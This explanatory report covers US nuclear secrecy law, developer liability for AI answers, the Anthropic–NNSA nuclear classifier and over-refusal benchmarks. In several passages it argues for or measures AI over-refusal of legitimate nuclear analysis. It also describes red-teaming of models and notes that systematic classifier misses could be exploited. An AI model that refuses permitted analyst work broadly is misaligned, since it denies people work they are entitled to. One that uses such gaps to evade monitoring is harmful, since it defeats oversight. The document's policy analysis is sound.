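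The most debatable part of Warren's reasoning was his comparison of the two possible mistakes. If he wrongly blocked the article, a later court could correct the error, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. Almost any restriction looks justified if one compares the modest harm it does with the worst imaginable outcome and ignores how likely that outcome is. Warren was not relying on fear alone, since he did find that the article could speed up a weapons programme. AI developers risk the same error when they weigh an analyst's lost time against a nuclear explosion.

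### How the secret got out

The injunction made the case difficult to discuss. In June, Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told Minnesota Public Radio (1979) that he could not confirm or deny what other publications printed about the subject. By then, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had sent a reporter to public libraries in two cities to see what he could learn there.

The government also tried to restrict access to other documents. According to EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, an investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union found highly technical reports on hydrogen bombs on open shelves in the Los Alamos library. The government reclassified the reports and closed the library. The department also classified a letter from physicists at Argonne National Laboratory telling a senator where to find the alleged secret in public sources. Seven newspapers then printed the letter. When *The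 Progressive* asked Warren to lift the injunction, he replied with a secret opinion that the defendants never got to read.

The case ended because of a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected documents on nuclear weapons and was not a party to the lawsuit. He wrote at length to another senator, describing what he believed the secret to be, and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* published the letter on 16 September 1979. The government dropped the case the next day because little was left to protect, and the appeals court dismissed it without ruling on Warren's decision. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to the magazine's own account on vLex. *The Progressive* printed the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

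The case settled little legally. A preliminary ruling by one district judge binds no other court, and no appeals court has decided whether the government can enforce the born-secret rule against a publisher. But the case gave both sides evidence. The government could point out that a capable outsider had assembled public fragments into something it considered secret. Its critics could answer that the lawsuit turned a small magazine's article into national news and encouraged Hansen and others to look for the same information.

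### A laser process from Australia

SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers, was a new invention, whereas Morland had rediscovered something the government already knew. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had been developing it since 1992, and in 1996 the American enrichment company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop it further. In June 2001 the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) announced that the Secretary had classified parts of it as privately generated Restricted Data. The notice did not name the parts.

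The owners did not object. Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, quoted an official who called the process "non-adversarial". The department had introduced the requirement for a written decision and a public notice in 1998, after public interest groups criticised the idea of classifying private information.

Such classification is evidently rare, but SILEX is not the only case, as it seemed to be for some years. Secrecy News corrected that impression after officials recalled another laser enrichment technology and some fusion research by the private company KMS Fusion in the early 1970s. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission had also asked anyone who demonstrated a new way of separating isotopes to report it, so that the commission could tell them what was secret.

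A company can usually tolerate this kind of secrecy because it knows what it has invented and can negotiate with the department. Analysts are in a worse position. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed a laser enrichment plant in North Carolina in 2012, arms control groups argued that the process posed distinctive proliferation risks, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Anyone without a clearance had to debate those risks without the technical details that would best show how large they were.

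### The rule against commenting

Under the regulations in the eCFR, Restricted Data stays classified even if someone publishes or otherwise discloses it without authorisation. Officials may consider declassifying it if the disclosure is credible enough.

People with access to Restricted Data must also not confirm or expand on the accuracy of possibly secret information in public sources. This "no comment" rule exists because the public record contains both correct and incorrect claims. If ten articles give ten different values, a weapons scientist who says that the fourth is right has disclosed the secret, even though that value was already published. According to training slides from EFCOG, a group of Department of Energy contractors, the rule does not forbid cleared staff to use public sources or to talk about their work in general.

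Many of the best-qualified nonproliferation analysts used to work in government laboratories, and their duty to protect Restricted Data does not end when they leave. If they notice an error in a chatbot's answer about a weapon, they may not be allowed to correct it. Even marking the answer as wrong could reveal information to the developer, which may use such feedback in training.

The same reasoning makes very precise filters risky. If a developer had a secret list of correct facts and blocked only answers that matched it, a user could try several values and learn from the refusal which was right. A filter that blocks the whole topic reveals much less, but refuses more legitimate questions. Some over-refusal on weapons details may therefore be necessary to keep refusals from confirming secret facts. That argument does not apply to open subjects such as separative work, where there is no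 secret value to discover.

### Who communicates when a model answers?

The communication offence applies to "whoever" has Restricted Data and passes it to another person. The regulations define "person" to include individuals, companies and governments, and an AI model is none of these. If a model's answer contained Restricted Data, a court would have to decide whether the developer, the user or someone else had communicated it.

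When a model runs on the company's own servers, the developer is the obvious candidate for liability, because its equipment produces the answer and sends it to the user. Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that a court would find liability for an answer containing secret nuclear information, even if the model assembled it from public sources. They add that the Secretary of Energy or the NRC could subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs.

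When a user runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer is no longer involved, so the relevant communication would be the earlier release of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the weights themselves might be born secret if users could retrieve nuclear secrets from them. For a model behind effective filters, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret.

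The regulations offer some support for this view, since they treat anything in electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information as classified matter. But it is hard to say what a model contains. A model might have memorised a secret passage, or it might derive the same fact from ordinary physics during a long conversation. If being able to derive the secret counts as containing it, the same could be true of a physics graduate or any sufficiently capable reasoning system.

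*The Progressive*'s editors chose a specific article, read it and intended to publish it, whereas an AI developer does not read most answers before users see them. A user may also have supplied much of the reasoning, so a court might regard the user as a participant, especially if the user then posts the result. An AI company that deliberately offered a nuclear weapons advice service would be much more like the magazine.

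### Must the developer expect harm?

The more serious version of the offence is unlikely to apply to an ordinary AI company, because no such company intends to injure the United States. The less serious version requires "reason to believe such data will be utilized to injure the United States" or to give a foreign nation an advantage.

Zhang and Henderson argue that developers could satisfy this test more easily than they might expect. They read Warren as inferring the defendants' reason to believe largely from how harmful the article was. They also note that AI companies publicly warn about nuclear risks from their models. A prosecutor could quote those warnings as evidence that a developer had reason to expect harm.

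The opposing reading relies on the statute's wording, which requires reason to believe that the data *will* be used to cause harm. A general warning that a model might someday help somebody is weaker than that. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court interpreted similar words in the Espionage Act as requiring bad faith. Officials had also warned *The Progressive*'s editors, by telephone and in person, that the article contained Restricted Data, whereas a developer whose model unexpectedly produces one bad answer among millions has had no such specific warning.

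The second reading seems stronger when the government brings a criminal case against a developer that takes reasonable precautions. That would change if the department identified a dangerous answer and the developer left it available. An injunction is easier to imagine than a prosecution, because the government would be trying to stop a future disclosure, and Warren was willing to grant one on limited evidence.

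If courts treated warnings and test results as proof of guilt, companies would have a reason to investigate less and publish fewer of their findings. Zhang and Henderson instead want the government to set clear thresholds and a process for evaluations, particularly for smaller developers without informal contacts in Washington. This matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the files after release.

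### What scholars propose to do with the Act

Zhang and Henderson treat the Act as a law that may already apply to AI. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis of ways to constrain dangerous AI, uses the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research and argues that Congress must authorize such controls. Under that approach, the Act is a model for new legislation, which could have its own definitions, procedures and appeals.

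If existing law already makes some AI outputs secret, a cautious developer has a reason to refuse broadly now, including when analysts ask. A new statute could explicitly protect legitimate research, or it could be as broad as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and apply to a technology with many more users.

Zhang and Henderson also warn that the Atomic Energy Act may displace state rules about nuclear information. Because the Act does not expressly preserve state powers in this area, they think courts might leave the regulation of nuclear secrets entirely to the federal government. They discuss SB 1047, a California bill that would have made AI developers liable for certain catastrophic harms, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

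Even so, they are unsure whether secrecy is the right tool. If ordinary people could use AI to reconstruct what Morland and Phillips worked out, governments might do better to focus on later steps towards a weapon. For a nuclear weapon, the obvious later step is obtaining fissile material, which remains hard however good an explanation of the weapon someone has.

### Does the First Amendment protect the answer?

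The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains government, not private companies, so an analyst has no free-speech claim against Anthropic or OpenAI for refusing to answer a question. A free-speech issue arises if the government punishes a developer for an answer or orders it to block one.

Scholars disagree about whether a model's output is speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally protects it, partly because people have a right to receive information and to use tools to create their own speech. Peter Salib disagreed in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), arguing that nobody is communicating when a model generates text, because neither the developer nor the user has decided its content.

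Courts have barely begun to address whether a chatbot's words are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to hold at that early stage that they were. The ruling left the question open, and the case did not involve secrets.

The right to receive information fits an analyst's interest better than any right of the machine does. Someone who asks a model to explain a public IAEA report wants material for an article or a briefing, both of which the First Amendment clearly covers. But a court could still block fully protected speech in a weapons case. Warren accepted that Morland's article was protected speech and blocked it anyway because he thought it fell within an exception. If a court decided that a model's outputs were not speech, the government could restrict many answers far less dangerous than a bomb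 design without meeting the demanding test for such an exception.

### Can a developer know what is secret?

The government does not publish its detailed classification guides. Under the regulations, even unclassified guides go only to people who need them. Cleared experts who recognise a secret in a model's answer may not confirm it to an uncleared engineer, so a developer that wants to comply cannot simply ask them whether an answer is correct.

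The communication offence does not expressly require the person to know that the information is Restricted Data, whereas the offence for government insiders requires them to know this or have reason to know it. A prosecutor could argue from this difference that Congress meant outsiders to be liable without such knowledge. That would be harsh on someone who has no access to the guides, and a court might well avoid it by reading the "reason to believe" test strictly.

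The public presumptions help with many questions. They show, for example, that the theory of enrichment is normally open and that detailed weapon designs are normally secret. They help less with cases in between, such as when a model combines several open papers on a critical component. The department could settle such a case by reviewing the model's answer, but the government sued *The Progressive* after its editors submitted an article for review. An AI company also produces far too many answers to submit each one.

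An agency with clearances can reduce the problem by giving a company indicators written at a classification level that can be shared, as NNSA has done. The company then knows which patterns to watch for without learning the secrets behind them. It still can't use the indicators to tell whether a particular blocked answer was true, secret or merely about a flagged subject.

### Exporting nuclear knowledge

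A separate regulation, 10 CFR Part 810, controls American help for nuclear activities abroad and applies to information that is not secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nobody may directly or indirectly take part in producing special nuclear material outside the United States without permission from the Secretary of Energy. Under Department of Energy guidance, the controlled help includes physical documents, electronic transfers, and the transfer of knowledge and expertise.

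The Department of Energy's *10 CFR Part 810* (2015) compares the 1986 version of the rule with the current one, which took effect on 25 March 2015. Under the rule, the Secretary of Energy has given general authorisation for some work, while other work needs specific permission. Enrichment and reprocessing technology are among the most sensitive subjects. NNSA administers the rule, which is meant to let American companies trade in civil nuclear technology without helping a weapons programme.

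According to the Department of Energy, Part 810 does not cover the transfer of publicly available information or technology, or of the results of fundamental research. This exclusion is the most important provision for analysts. It lets an American researcher send a published paper on enrichment to a colleague in Brazil, and presumably lets a model summarise the same paper for a Brazilian user.

Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Fundamental Research* warns laboratory staff that the exclusions for research results and public information apply only under certain conditions, and that qualified people must check whether a project meets them. An engineer who used only textbooks to solve a production problem at a foreign enrichment plant might still be providing expertise that needs permission. An AI model could provide similar help over a long conversation by applying public knowledge to the plant's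 data.

A developer could therefore reasonably treat explaining published work, which is mainly what analysts need, differently from giving technical support to a plant. Verification researchers may come closer to the limit when they work with foreign partners on unpublished equipment, though equipment for checking a warhead does not produce nuclear material. Unlike the offence of communicating Restricted Data, the requirement for permission applies whether or not anyone expects the help to injure the United States.

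### Other countries' secrets

Other nuclear states have their own laws, and the American regulations cover some of their secrets. The eCFR text has separate provisions for British and Canadian programmes, for atomic energy information that foreign governments share under security agreements, and for classified data from the gas centrifuge programme of Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. A fact that is public under American law could still be secret in one of those countries.

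Britain protects official information mainly through the Official Secrets Acts, which apply most heavily to officials and contractors. British regulations from 2004 also prohibit certain disclosures of uranium enrichment technology, so private people outside the United States can break nuclear secrecy laws too. The American rule is unusual because a private person's own idea can be classified before any official has heard of it.

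An AI company may have users, staff and servers in several of these countries, and a British analyst who uses an American model has to consider both countries' rules. Enforcement varies much more than the rules do. An American court can order a California company to change its service, but it has little power over a Chinese developer that has already released an open-weight model, except through American firms that host the files.

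## How do nuclear security agencies help to decide what models refuse?

Secrecy law keeps an AI company from learning exactly which nuclear facts it should withhold, and the "no comment" rule stops cleared experts from telling it. Government agencies know which facts are dangerous, but they can't give a company's engineers a list of them because the list would also be secret. They also can't freely read the company's chats to see what people ask.

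The best-documented attempt to get around this is Anthropic's work with NNSA, which began in 2024. NNSA maintains the US nuclear arsenal and runs programmes to stop other countries and terrorists from acquiring weapons, so it has the knowledge Anthropic lacks. It also has its own interest in what outsiders can find out.

### Tests in a classified environment

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a technical report published with the model in 2026, dates the formal partnership to February 2024. NNSA staff began "red teaming" an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in a top secret computing environment in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Red teamers deliberately try to get harmful answers out of a model.

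A tester who typed a classified detail into the ordinary Claude service would disclose it to Anthropic. On a classified system, testers can ask questions based on secret knowledge and compare the answers with secret documents.

The disadvantage is that Anthropic learns little about what the testers found. NNSA gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance", according to the system card. Anthropic does not run its own tests of its models for nuclear risks, and it does not publish NNSA's results.

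Biologists can learn much more from the same document. It reports that participants in a biology trial performed about twice as well with the model as a control group without it, although experts judged no plan both highly creative and likely to succeed. A biologist who considers the restrictions excessive can argue from such results. A nuclear analyst has no comparable results to cite and doesn't know whether NNSA found the models alarming or nearly useless. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models would not substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, but that judgement covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, and the company relies on its partners for the nuclear part.

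### From indicators to a classifier

After about a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic the indicators it could share. They are meant to separate conversations about developing nuclear weapons from conversations about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

A bank does something similar when it teaches its clerks to notice customers who split a large deposit into many small ones, but doesn't tell the clerks which accounts the police are watching. The clerks will catch some criminals and also question some honest shopkeepers.

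The two organisations then developed the classifier in a cycle:

1. Anthropic turned the indicators into a classifier.
2. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of artificial ones. Each had an expected label, either concerning or benign.
3. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent NNSA the results.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels and suggested changes.
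5. Anthropic revised the classifier and repeated the test.

Anthropic used artificial prompts so it would not have to show a government agency what its users had written. It used more than 300 of them, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

This process allowed each side to keep its own secrets, but it also left nobody with the full picture.

| Information | NNSA | Anthropic | Outside analysts |
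|---|---|---|---|
| Secret facts behind the indicators | yes | no | no |
| The indicators | yes | yes | no |
| Results of the classified tests | yes | summary only | no |
| Artificial test prompts and labels | yes | yes | no |
| Users' real conversations | not used in the test | yes | only their own |
| Accuracy of the classifier in the test | yes | yes | three percentages |

### What the three percentages can support

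Anthropic published the results in August 2025. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. The company took this to suggest that the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning".

How far that conclusion holds depends on the number of benign prompts, which Anthropic did not give but which can be worked out. With no false positives, every error must have been a concerning prompt that the classifier missed. It missed 5.2% of those, and its errors made up 3.8% of the whole test. If *c* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then:

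0.052 × *c* = 0.038

This gives a *c* of about 0.73. The other 27% of prompts were benign, or roughly 80 out of 300.

A perfect score on 80 benign prompts is a good result, but the sample is small. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of benign conversations would still have about a 45% chance (0.99^80) of making no errors on 80 independent prompts. The chance of a perfect score stays above 5%, a common statistical cut-off, for any false-positive rate below about 3.7%, so the test can't rule out those rates. To rule out rates above 0.1% by the same standard, Anthropic would need about 3,000 benign prompts without an error.

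These differences matter because most people who discuss nuclear subjects are not trying to build a weapon. Anthropic has not published the share of nuclear conversations that are concerning, but suppose, purely hypothetically, that 100 out of 100,000 were. The classifier would catch about 95 of them, whatever its false-positive rate.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Benign conversations flagged | Share of all flags that fall on benign users |
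|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 3,700 | 97% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 91% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 51% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 10% |

The classifier may well belong in the bottom row of this table, but the published test can't show which of the four rows is right. At 0.01%, nearly every flag would deserve a reviewer's attention, while at 1% the reviewer would clear ten innocent users for each suspicious one and might start to skim.

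An average rate is also a poor guide to how often analysts are wrongly flagged, because false positives are probably not spread evenly. A question about radiotherapy is easy to recognise as benign. Someone estimating how quickly Iran could produce weapon-grade uranium has a policy purpose, but the conversation is full of weapons terms. If most of the 80 benign prompts were like the radiotherapy question, the test hardly covered questions like the one about Iran. An analyst who had 500 nuclear conversations a year would get about five false flags at a rate of 1%, and 50 if the rate for that kind of question were 10%.

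The classifier's results on the prompts may also overstate how well it works. Anthropic refined it over several rounds using NNSA's feedback, and any system tends to do well on examples its developers have already used to improve it. Developers usually address this by keeping some examples aside for a final test. Anthropic does not say whether it did so.

The test also had a more basic limit, which would remain even with 3,000 prompts. It measured how well the classifier follows NNSA's criteria, but not whether those criteria suit the work of people outside government. A false positive here is a prompt that the classifier flags even though its expected label is benign. If a question about why Iran's centrifuges keep failing is concerning under NNSA's criteria, flagging an analyst who asks it is scored as correct.

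The 5.2% of concerning prompts that the classifier missed are less worrying if the misses were random, because a weapons project would need many questions and the classifier would probably catch some of them. If the misses had something in common, such as a particular phrasing, a patient user could find and exploit it.

### What happened with real users

When Anthropic announced the results, it was already running the classifier on real conversations, as an experimental addition that monitored "a percentage of Claude traffic". Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) described this inaccurately. It said that the classifier could "block" concerning conversations, such as ones about building nuclear reactors, but Anthropic had described monitoring, and the indicators were meant not to flag conversations about nuclear energy.

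An analyst whose conversation is monitored still gets an answer, while one who is refused does not. But the company may later examine the monitored conversation, which reduces the analyst's privacy and could count against the account. The published evidence on the NNSA classifier covers which conversations are flagged, so it can't show how often Claude refuses nuclear questions. NNSA may influence refusals in other ways, since Anthropic says the results of the secret tests inform its protective measures more generally.

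Real conversations were more varied than the artificial ones. When nuclear weapons and the Middle East were heavily in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about current events. Anthropic cleared these using a second tool, which provides more context by summarising several flagged conversations together.

The company presents this as evidence that several tools work better than one, which is fair. But it also shows that false positives rose with public interest in a nuclear crisis, when journalists and analysts most need quick answers. A later review can clear the user's record, but if the classifier had been blocking answers, the review might have come after the user's deadline. The extra context may also help an analyst less than it helps a newspaper reader, because the reader's other conversations are probably about ordinary subjects, while the analyst's may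 all be about enrichment.

Anthropic reports that the classifier flagged test prompts from the company's own red teamers, who did not know it was running, and presents this as evidence that it catches real threats. This is a better test than the artificial prompts because the testers could not adjust to the classifier. However, they wrote deliberately concerning prompts, while a proliferator would try to sound harmless. Anthropic gives no figure for attempts at real misuse.

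### Does the model know anything secret?

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, questions whether there is anything to protect. She is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear*, a WIRED article (Gault, 2025), reported her criticism. According to the AI Now Institute's summary, she considers Anthropic's promise both a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

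Anthropic replied in the article that it does much of its safety work to prepare for risks that future models may pose, and that the classifier is an example.

Khlaaf is right that a model can't recite a secret document it has never seen. She also identifies a weakness in any secret test. If NNSA's testers got nothing dangerous out of Claude 3 Sonnet, the public can't tell whether its restrictions worked or it had nothing to reveal. Her argument is weaker for a model that can work out a secret from public facts, as Howard Morland did for his article on the hydrogen bomb. Models have also become much more capable since 2024, which favours Anthropic's reply.

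If Khlaaf is right, every false positive hinders analysts without any benefit, and the developer should loosen the restrictions. If Anthropic is right, the classifier will be useful mainly for future models, which is a reason to develop it now but not necessarily to refuse borderline questions on a model that can't give dangerous answers.

### Guarding the material first

Other specialists accept that AI models might help someone work towards a nuclear weapon but think the discussion has focused on the wrong kind of help. Sarah Case Lackner, a former nuclear security officer at the IAEA, and Zaheed Kara, an AI safety researcher, argue that the most urgent concern is the security of nuclear material and facilities (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, 2025).

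They argue that a terrorist group would need to get fissile material from somebody else. No such group could probably build a modern weapon, but one might be able to build a crude weapon using already public information. The main obstacle is therefore the guards, walls and alarms around the material. A developer can help to protect those barriers without discussing how a nuclear device works, so much of the useful work requires no weapons secrets.

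The report is based on meetings and consultations between AI developers and nuclear security experts in the second half of 2025. The participants worried mainly that a model could combine large amounts of public information about a facility, such as licensing documents and environmental studies, and draw conclusions that few people would have the patience or skill to reach. They expected this to help an attacker most in choosing a target and planning an attack. An attacker would probably still need to get inside the most dangerous facilities. Some experts doubted that the newest models added much, because other software can already sift large amounts of data.

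Case Lackner and Kara conclude that most of the responsibility for reducing these risks will fall on the nuclear security community, because developers can't anticipate every facility and restrictions on open-weight models are easy to remove. They want regulators and plant operators to reconsider how much to publish, and recommend regular informal meetings where AI developers and the nuclear security community can share sensitive information without attribution.

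The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, funded the workshops. A conclusion that assigns most of the work to others is convenient for the forum's members. But the authors describe their research as independent, and the underlying point about fissile material was made long before chatbots existed.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* similarly says that developers without detailed information about threats struggle to design tests or decide what level of capability would be dangerous. It also says knowledge that is harmful on its own is harder to identify in the nuclear field than in biology or chemistry. It suggests that strengthening nuclear facilities may be more useful than concentrating on what models can do. The Forum now has a working group on nuclear issues, whose future work may include designing tests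 that use no classified information.

By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), a preprint on how technology affects the detection of secret programmes, argues that language models may soon replace some of the skilled people a state needs to design and hide a bomb. In the worst case, it argues, they could rival whole weapon design teams within a few years. The preprint acknowledges that models' expertise is often narrow and less reliable than human researchers'. Its simulations explore what would happen if tools for proliferators improved faster than tools for detection, but they are not evidence that this will happen.

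The disagreement is partly about who the proliferator is. Guards and fences do little to stop a government that makes its own nuclear material, so the preprint gives a reason to keep restricting some technical help even if every stockpile is well guarded.

A shift towards protecting facilities might not make analysts' work easier. Case Lackner and Kara want developers to stop models from reconstructing non-public information about sensitive matters such as a facility's layout. That is sensible for a civilian power plant, but researchers looking for Iran's 60% enriched uranium do much the same when they infer from satellite images where tunnels lead and what a building is for. A rule against working out the layout of nuclear sites could therefore block analysts who study images, even if it didn't affect those who calculate breakout times. To avoid this, the developer would have to treat a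 suspected secret enrichment plant differently from a guarded store in a country that follows the rules, which takes political as well as technical judgement.

### Other companies and other governments

NNSA's indicators could influence companies other than Anthropic, which said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could work with NNSA in the same way. Participation is voluntary. If many companies adopted similar criteria, a proliferator could not simply switch to a less careful product, but an overly broad indicator would also cause many products to refuse an analyst's legitimate requests.

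OpenAI has relied more openly on people with clearances. In January 2025 it announced an agreement to give about 15,000 scientists at US national laboratories access to its models, including for reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear material. OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review the uses and advise on safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. A cleared employee can understand why a request is dangerous, while an engineer with a list of indicators may not. But the employee can't explain the reason to uncleared colleagues who train the public model.

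The agreement covered government scientists' use of OpenAI's models, and it doesn't show how the company decides what ChatGPT tells everyone else. There is a clue in the system card for o3-mini from the same month, where OpenAI wrote that its tests of the model on nuclear topics had used only unclassified information and that a full assessment would require the Department of Energy's help.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a group. Google uses the threshold to decide when to strengthen its protections, but an analyst can't use it to predict which nuclear questions Google's Gemini models will answer.

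The US government has also arranged broader testing. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models for national security risks before release. That October, President Biden directed the Department of Energy and other agencies to test AI systems in classified settings. Governments can learn from these tests what a model can do, but unlike the NNSA project, the tests don't automatically produce criteria for individual conversations.

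Britain has similar expertise in the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and AWE, the state-owned organisation that makes the country's warheads. A second government's view could be a useful check on NNSA's criteria, but it might not be very independent, because Britain and the United States have exchanged nuclear weapons information under an agreement since 1958. AWE would probably need American consent to share anything based on that information.

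### The order to stop using Anthropic

Anthropic's cooperation with NNSA depended on good relations with the US government, which broke down in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow it to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, though he gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and signed an agreement with OpenAI the next day, NDTV Profit (2026) reported.

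The order's effect on the nuclear work was uncertain from the start. An NNSA spokesperson said that the Department of Energy was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude, according to *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026). It remains unclear whether the review ended NNSA's tests. The order could be read to cover not only ordinary office uses, such as drafting letters, but also testing a model for dangers.

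Other evidence is ambiguous. When Anthropic joined the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a programme for AI in science, in December 2025, it listed the classifier among its "past projects" with the department. This may mean only that they had finished building it, because the system card of February 2026 still described the partnership in the present tense. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026 after the order, described weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, while the version of its scaling policy adopted in May 2025 also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. The order probably did not cause this change, since a rewritten policy had taken effect three days earlier.

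The break with the government was also incomplete. In June 2026 an official said that US intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to test Mythos on classified computer systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*. The tests were about computer security, so they don't show that the nuclear work continued. The same month, Trump set up a voluntary process in which the government could spend up to a month examining advanced models for national security risks before their release. NNSA could in principle take part.

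Anthropic can keep running the classifier without NNSA because it already has the software and the indicators, but it can't replace the classified tests. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, and a more capable model might be dangerous in conversations that the indicators from 2025 do not cover. Some of the old indicators might also be needlessly strict. Without cleared testers, the company could not easily discover either problem.

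### Who can question the criteria?

Working with an agency gives a developer expertise and some legal protection, because the government would find it awkward to prosecute the failure of a filter that its own experts had checked. This protection is informal. If a company ignores one of the agency's indicators because it flags too many analysts, and the model then gives a dangerous answer, a prosecutor could treat the indicator as a warning. Refusing a legitimate question carries no comparable legal risk, so a developer with good legal advice will tend to apply the indicators broadly.

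Analysts have little power to get restrictions loosened. An analyst who thinks a conversation was wrongly flagged can ask the developer to check whether the classifier misread it. If the classifier applied the indicator correctly, the analyst is objecting to the indicator itself, which they can't see. Anthropic may not know the reason for the indicator, and NNSA may not be able to give it. There is good reason to keep the indicators from the public, since a proliferator could use them to avoid detection, but secrecy also protects badly drafted indicators from criticism.

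The criteria also reflect the priorities of one government. NNSA has reason to worry about some questions, such as those about American warheads and their weaknesses, that would not embarrass officials in Vienna or Brasília. Some analysts study those warheads, and many analysts are not American. Anthropic (2025) has said that it wants to help the United States and closely allied democracies keep a technological advantage, and it set up an advisory council of former US officials for this purpose. In June 2026 the US administration directed the company to keep all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the concern behind the order did not justify it, but complied by disabling the models for every customer. International inspectors who depended on the models would have lost access regardless of what they had asked.

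NNSA is still a reasonable choice of partner. No international body could easily do the same job, because the IAEA doesn't collect weapons designs and no nuclear state would want to give it any. A company working alone would probably write broader rules, since it would have no way of knowing which subjects are safe.

NNSA and the developers could still open part of the process without revealing what they look for. The Department of Energy already publishes a list of nuclear subjects that officials should presume to be open, so NNSA could confirm that questions confined to those subjects should not count as concerning. Analysts could also write the several thousand benign prompts that the 2025 test lacked, based on their work on breakout times, detector statistics and front companies. NNSA would label the prompts, and Anthropic could run them through the classifier and publish a false-positive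 rate for each kind of work. If NNSA labelled some routine questions as concerning, the analysts would at least learn which ones, even if the agency could not say why.

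## How much do refusals hamper analysts in practice?

A mistaken flag harms an analyst only if it leads to a refusal, a worse answer or trouble with their account. How often this happens is unknown, because no known study counts refusals among nonproliferation analysts, and the published test of Anthropic's nuclear classifier measured only flags. The nearest evidence comes from a safety benchmark that includes some nuclear questions, and from studies of other professions whose ordinary vocabulary sounds dangerous.

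### Forty-seven nuclear prompts

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. It pairs each of 500 prompts written to trick a model into giving dangerous help with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. A model's over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts it refuses. Of the 500 pairs, 180 concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and 47 of those are radiological or nuclear.

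The researchers tested 26 models from 2024 and 2025. Of the 180 harmless weapons-related prompts, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 50 (27.8%), OpenAI's o3 refused 21 (11.7%), and DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model, refused none. On the adversarial prompts, DeepSeek R1 had the worst risk score, 78 out of 100, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best, 14. But a model can refuse far fewer harmless prompts without a large increase in risk. Anthropic's later Claude Sonnet 4, with extended reasoning, refused only 4% of all the harmless prompts, compared with 21.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its risk score was less than 6 points higher.

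Knight and colleagues give no over-refusal score for the nuclear prompts alone. With only 47 prompts, such a score would be imprecise, since a model that refused none could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 6%. The harmless prompts also seem easier than many of an analyst's questions. The paper's main example pairs a request for a nerve agent with one for aspirin, and other harmless prompts ask about history. The prompt writers' listed backgrounds range from anthropology to computer science but include no nuclear specialty. A model that handles all these prompts well might still refuse to estimate how quickly Iran could enrich its 60% uranium further.

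The benchmark's over-refusal scores are also out of date. The leaderboard on Scale AI's *Fortress* page gives them for models up to mid-2025, but newer models, such as Meta's Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.6, have only a risk score. Scale has published the 500 pairs, so anyone with access to current models could run the nuclear ones in an afternoon.

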